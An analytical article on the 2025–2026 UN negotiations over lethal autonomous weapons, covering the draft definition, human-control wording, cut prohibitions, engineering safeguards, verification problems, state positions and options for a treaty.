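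A group of governmental experts does the detailed work. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the group formally began in 2017 and adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019, one of which is that people cannot delegate responsibility for obeying the law of war to machines. In 2021, most parties wanted to open treaty negotiations but could not get consensus. Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for the failure.

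The group's next major mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. This wording avoided the dispute over a treaty, so delegates who opposed one could help write a text that might become one. The group met formally for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch. Its report is dated 4 September 2026, although the chair stopped the clock that evening and the delegates finished in the early hours of the 5th.

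### A definition based on what a weapon can do

Paragraph 25 describes which weapons the report covers. Before the group adopted it, in den Bosch put the shared understanding of the paragraph on record, according to an automatic United Nations transcript that has no official status. Because the paragraph says "is capable of", a weapon counts if it can identify, select and engage targets by itself, whatever its designers intended. The group considered but did not adopt definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function.

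The American directive relies more on intention, defining a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. Suppose a company sells a drone for pilots to steer, but the drone's software can also search for targets. The drone is an autonomous weapon under paragraph 25, but officials could argue that it is semi-autonomous under the directive because nobody intends to use the search function.

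Paragraph 25 treats groups of targets the same way as the directive. It excludes weapons that attack a particular formation identified by the people who plan or carry out the attack, but covers weapons that pick their own targets from a class.

Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that the chair put the word "identify" back beside "select and engage" in the draft discussed in January 2026, and that some observers feared this would narrow the definition. If a weapon has to perform all three functions to count, a government could leave one of them nominally to a person and claim that the rules don't apply. The chair added a subparagraph to address this concern, but some observers thought it inadequate.

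### "Control and human judgment"

The December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This phrase left open when people should exercise that control. In an earlier round, the chair had asked whether the phrase allowed people to exercise control indirectly, "before the system autonomously selects and engages a target", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

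By September the phrase had become "control and human judgment". Because "human" no longer comes before "control", a reader could take the control to be a machine's. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the older wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. The campaigners' word, "meaningful", was also dropped, and one event held alongside the talks had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

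Türkiye joined the consensus only after recording its interpretation of the text. It said that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, and that paragraph 36(d) allows a weapon to act autonomously within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". Under that interpretation, approving a list of targets hours before a shot could be enough. Article 36 rejected this kind of advance consent in 2013.

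Sari (2026), a professor of international law, sees a problem with ending control at activation. The law of war requires attackers to verify their targets, and he argues that they cannot fully do so when they switch on an autonomous weapon. If the weapon finds its target an hour later, the machine has to do some of the verification then. The text requires people to exercise judgment, but at least one state that accepted it believes it allows them to finish doing so before anyone knows what the weapon will hit.

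### What the text forbids, and what delegates cut

The July draft had four paragraphs of prohibitions. According to ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the most important paragraph prohibited autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. The December draft also prohibited making civilians the object of attack. It barred states from making or acquiring weapons that cannot be used in compliance with the law of war, except in small numbers for training and for developing countermeasures. Some observers called this exception a loophole. The chair had taken it from the treaty on cluster munitions but left out that treaty's requirement that states report what they keep.

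These prohibitions add little to existing law, which already bans deliberate attacks on civilians and weapons that strike indiscriminately. Türkiye went further and stated for the record that even the word "must" reflects only the duties each state already has.

Delegates weakened the text shortly before adopting it. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft circulated on 3 September, one day before the report's official date. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes the main cuts and says that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text:

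- References to design and development went, which makes the text less useful for stopping a bad weapon before an army has it.
- The scope shrank from international law in general to the law of war. Police forces mostly operate under human rights law, so their use of such weapons would largely fall outside.
- The reference to ethical considerations went.
- So did the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

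The last cut may matter most to engineers. In den Bosch later told delegates that the safety measures still rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of a weapon "can be understood", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But a commander can understand a weapon and still find it unreliable. If tests show that a drone picks the wrong vehicle one time in ten, knowing that error rate tells the commander what to expect but doesn't make the drone safer.

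### What an engineer could build in

Designers are responsible for only some of the agreed measures. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces several measures to the group's 2023 report, which called for operator training and limits on targets, duration and area. The table combines these with measures from the later drafts and adds a means of deactivation. Engineers could use deactivation to enforce several of the other measures.

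| Measure | What a designer can build | What still depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on types of target | Software that refuses to attack anything outside a list | Who writes the list, and whether it suits the place |
| Limits on area and duration | A virtual fence and a timer | The values that the commander sets |
| No change to the mission without a person | Settings that lock after launch | Who may unlock them, and on what evidence |
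| Deactivation | A stop command, or a timer that disarms the weapon | Somebody noticing in time that it should stop |
| Effects that users can understand | Tests in realistic and varied conditions | Whether the commander learns the results |
| Operator training | Simulators | Nearly everything else |
| Legal review | Records for the lawyers to examine | The lawyers' judgement and independence |

Unlike stop commands, timers still work when a jammer has cut the link, but a timer set to six hours would limit very little. A geographic fence works only if the weapon can determine its position, which jamming of satellite signals can prevent. The sources for the September text give no maximum for duration or area.

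The rule on changing the mission also had a gap. In the version Acheson describes, the weapon could not "significantly" modify its parameters without a person. A programmer needs a number for "significantly". A drone allowed to widen its search area by 10 per cent whenever it finds nothing would cover more than twice the original area after eight widenings (1.1⁸ = 2.14), although no single change looks significant. A designer could prevent this by measuring every change against the area the commander first approved.

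### A ban for some weapons and rules for the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want it to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition of campaigners, wants to ban weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objects that the draft told states to maintain human control but did not make clear that weapons that inherently lack it are illegal.

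The International Committee of the Red Cross also wants two bans, on unpredictable weapons and on weapons that target people. The second ban would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The committee finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which using such a weapon would not risk breaking the law, because the law also protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also warns that if anyone develops such weapons, police forces, criminals or terrorists might use them.

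The Red Cross proposal would allow autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. A weapon could still attack a tank with people inside, because the tank is the target. A tank remains a military objective, whereas a bus that carries troops is one only while it does so, and may be full of schoolchildren by the time a drone finds it. The rule is fairly easy to put into software because it amounts to a short list of objects. It removes many of the cases in which the software would have to interpret what people are doing, but it doesn't help when the software misidentifies a lorry as a launcher.

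Earlier drafts included the restriction, but the chair's July version did not. The Red Cross nevertheless urged states to adopt that version as a basis for negotiation.

### The states that oppose binding rules

Russia gave its reasons at a preparatory meeting in September, according to the United Nations transcript. It believes existing law applies fully to these weapons, sees no convincing case for new restrictions, and argues that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. It accepts human control matters but wants each state to choose the "forms and methods".

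The claim about reducing harm could be true, since a weapon that recognises targets well might hit fewer bystanders than a tired gunner. But the analyst Rob Lee said in December that automatic recognition on Russia's own drones still made many errors. The demand that each state choose its own form of control is harder to defend, because a government could then describe almost any arrangement as control.

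The United States also maintains that existing law is enough. The Lieber Institute reports that American delegates have consistently opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control", while supporting the principle that humans remain responsible. A reasonable worry behind this position is that, if a treaty required human control at every stage, lawyers could argue that it outlawed Patriot's automatic mode, which may be the only way to stop a large salvo of missiles. An exception for missile defence would largely address this worry. In 2021 the United States proposed spending two years on a voluntary code of conduct rather than a treaty, but the proposal attracted little support.

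Israel also opposed binding rules, according to a Reuters account relayed by Khaama Press. Neither that account nor Human Rights Watch, which named Israel as an opponent in 2021, gives a reason, though Human Rights Watch grouped Israel with states that invest heavily in military AI. Campaigners suspect that all these governments simply want to develop such weapons without restrictions. They may well be right, but that doesn't answer the legal arguments.

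### What the Review Conference decided

The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva in mid-November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year, using the September text as its basis. Austria had already warned that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not settle any of the disagreements.

Russian objections to the procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings early in the week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). After an all-night session, the conference ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The parties agreed that the expert group would spend two years developing an instrument. Anews reported that the group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

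Press accounts of the same decision vary a good deal. The Guardian wrote that the talks had collapsed, whereas Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* described an agreement to develop a pact. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoeni, said some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". He and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of "elaborating" an instrument, and the "develop" in some reports is probably another translation of the same term.

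Nakamitsu called the mandate a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty remained possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, a group that funds work on the issue, said governments were "pushing the can down the road", according to the Associated Press report carried by WFTV.

The critics are closer to the truth, though the new mandate is a small step forward. The group previously had to write only elements of an instrument. It must now write the instrument itself and address its legal status, which was carefully kept out of the previous mandate. But the word "elaborate" doesn't commit any state to a treaty. The 2021 conference also told the group to "elaborate" possible measures, and no binding rules followed. Decisions still require consensus, so a state that blocked negotiations in 2026 can block a binding text in 2028.

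It is also hard to say exactly who prevented a better result. Campaigners mostly blamed Russia, but under a consensus rule other opponents can stay fairly quiet once one state has objected, so the United States may not have needed to object itself.

### Whether an inspector could tell

Suppose two armed drones come off the same production line. One fires only when a person sends a command, and the other has a setting that removes this requirement. They have the same airframe, camera, computer and radio, so an inspector who weighs and X-rays them would find no difference.

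Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a similar problem faced by nuclear missile inspectors, who had to distinguish the Soviet SS-20, which a treaty banned, from the SS-25, which it allowed. The missiles looked the same from outside, but their warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons, which inspectors could measure. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent test, because researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

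This is a serious obstacle to checking how a drone recognises a tank. It matters less for checking who gives the order to fire, because a few lines of ordinary code can block a shot until a command arrives, and an engineer can read those lines. It is harder to know whether the weapon will still run the same code next month.

Inspectors could place a target in front of the drone, withhold the command and see whether it fires. If it doesn't, the result applies only to that version with those settings, and the drone might still have a hidden mode that only a wartime code unlocks. Inspectors could also read the source code and confirm that its digital fingerprint matches the software on the drone. But Türkiye has stated for the record that nothing in the September report should require states to share source code or training data, and other governments would probably refuse to share their code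 too, since it could show an enemy how to defeat the weapon.

Sampling has limits too. If 50 drones in a fleet of 1,000 have the forbidden setting, and inspectors choose 20 at random and examine them perfectly, the chance that they find at least one is about

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 per cent.

That might deter a cautious government. But if the army waits until the inspectors leave and then adds the setting to its drones through an update, the chance of finding it falls to zero, however many drones the inspectors examine.

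Hardware would be easier to verify. Designers could put a separate receiver in the firing circuit so that the charge cannot go off without a coded signal from outside, much as a permissive action link blocks unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Inspectors could trace the wires, and removing the receivers from a thousand drones would take time and leave evidence. But a program could send the signal as easily as a person could. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the control station too, and even then they would learn little about whether a person or a program sends the signal in battle. Jammers could also block a signal that a drone needs at the end of its flight, so armies at war would have a strong reason to remove the receiver.

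Paragraph 25 raises a related problem. A drone with the forbidden setting already installed "is capable of" choosing its own targets and counts as an autonomous weapon, but a drone that would receive the setting in its next update presumably doesn't. A broader reading that covered anything an update could make autonomous would include most armed drones with a camera and a modern computer.

Some limits are physical and therefore easier to check. A drone with a 20-minute battery cannot search for targets for an hour, whatever its software allows. If a treaty limited the endurance of weapons able to choose their own targets, inspectors could measure that endurance, but they could not learn from it whether a person chose the target.

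A weapon might store each command with a digital signature showing which control station sent it. After an attack, investigators could compare these records with what happened. But the army would hold both the records and the signing keys, so it could withhold or forge the records. They would be most useful within a country, to commanders, courts or a parliament with the power to demand them.

Governments have accepted weapons treaties with little verification before, such as the convention's ban on blinding lasers, which has no inspection system. Under a similar rule on autonomous weapons, an officer told to switch off the human command would at least know that the order was illegal and could refuse it. But this will not do much to reassure a government that expects its enemy to cheat, and fear of cheating gives armies a strong reason to keep the ability to switch off human command.

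### Getting round the veto

Supporters of a treaty can start negotiations without Russia's agreement. Under Article 8 of the convention, a state can send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a new protocol, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). If a majority of the parties (at least 65) agree, he must convene a negotiating conference open to all states.

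Whether 65 would agree depends on which of several counts one uses:

| States | What they supported | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 163 | A General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument | Red Cross, quoted by Anews |
| 130 | A legally binding instrument | Stop Killer Robots |
| About 100 | Binding rules within a fairly short time | Reuters, relayed by Khaama Press |
| 76, including 70 parties to the convention | Moving to negotiations | Human Rights Watch |

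Only the last count lists parties to the convention separately, and its total of 70 is just five more than needed. A state that favours negotiations when everyone consents may not want to force them on Russia and the United States. Britain, for example, told the September meeting that any way forward should "command broad support". The new mandate also gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until 2028. A majority can call the conference, but adopting a protocol there might still require consensus, depending on the conference's rules.

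The other possibility is to negotiate a treaty outside the convention. Groups of willing states negotiated the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions this way, and Human Rights Watch has recommended the same for autonomous weapons since at least 2021. Negotiators could then include the ban on weapons that target people, which has no chance under consensus. Russia calls talks in any other forum counterproductive.

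The drawback is that the states with the most advanced weapons would stay away. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have not joined either of the earlier treaties. A treaty without them could still have some effect, because its members might refuse to sell components for banned weapons or to take part in operations that use them. But it would do little to protect a soldier trying to surrender to a drone used by a state outside the treaty, such as Russia.

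Article 8 looks like the better first step because it keeps the talks under the convention Russia says it prefers and would make opponents argue their case in public. If the expert group has not agreed on a binding text by 2028, supporters of such a text will risk little by trying Article 8.
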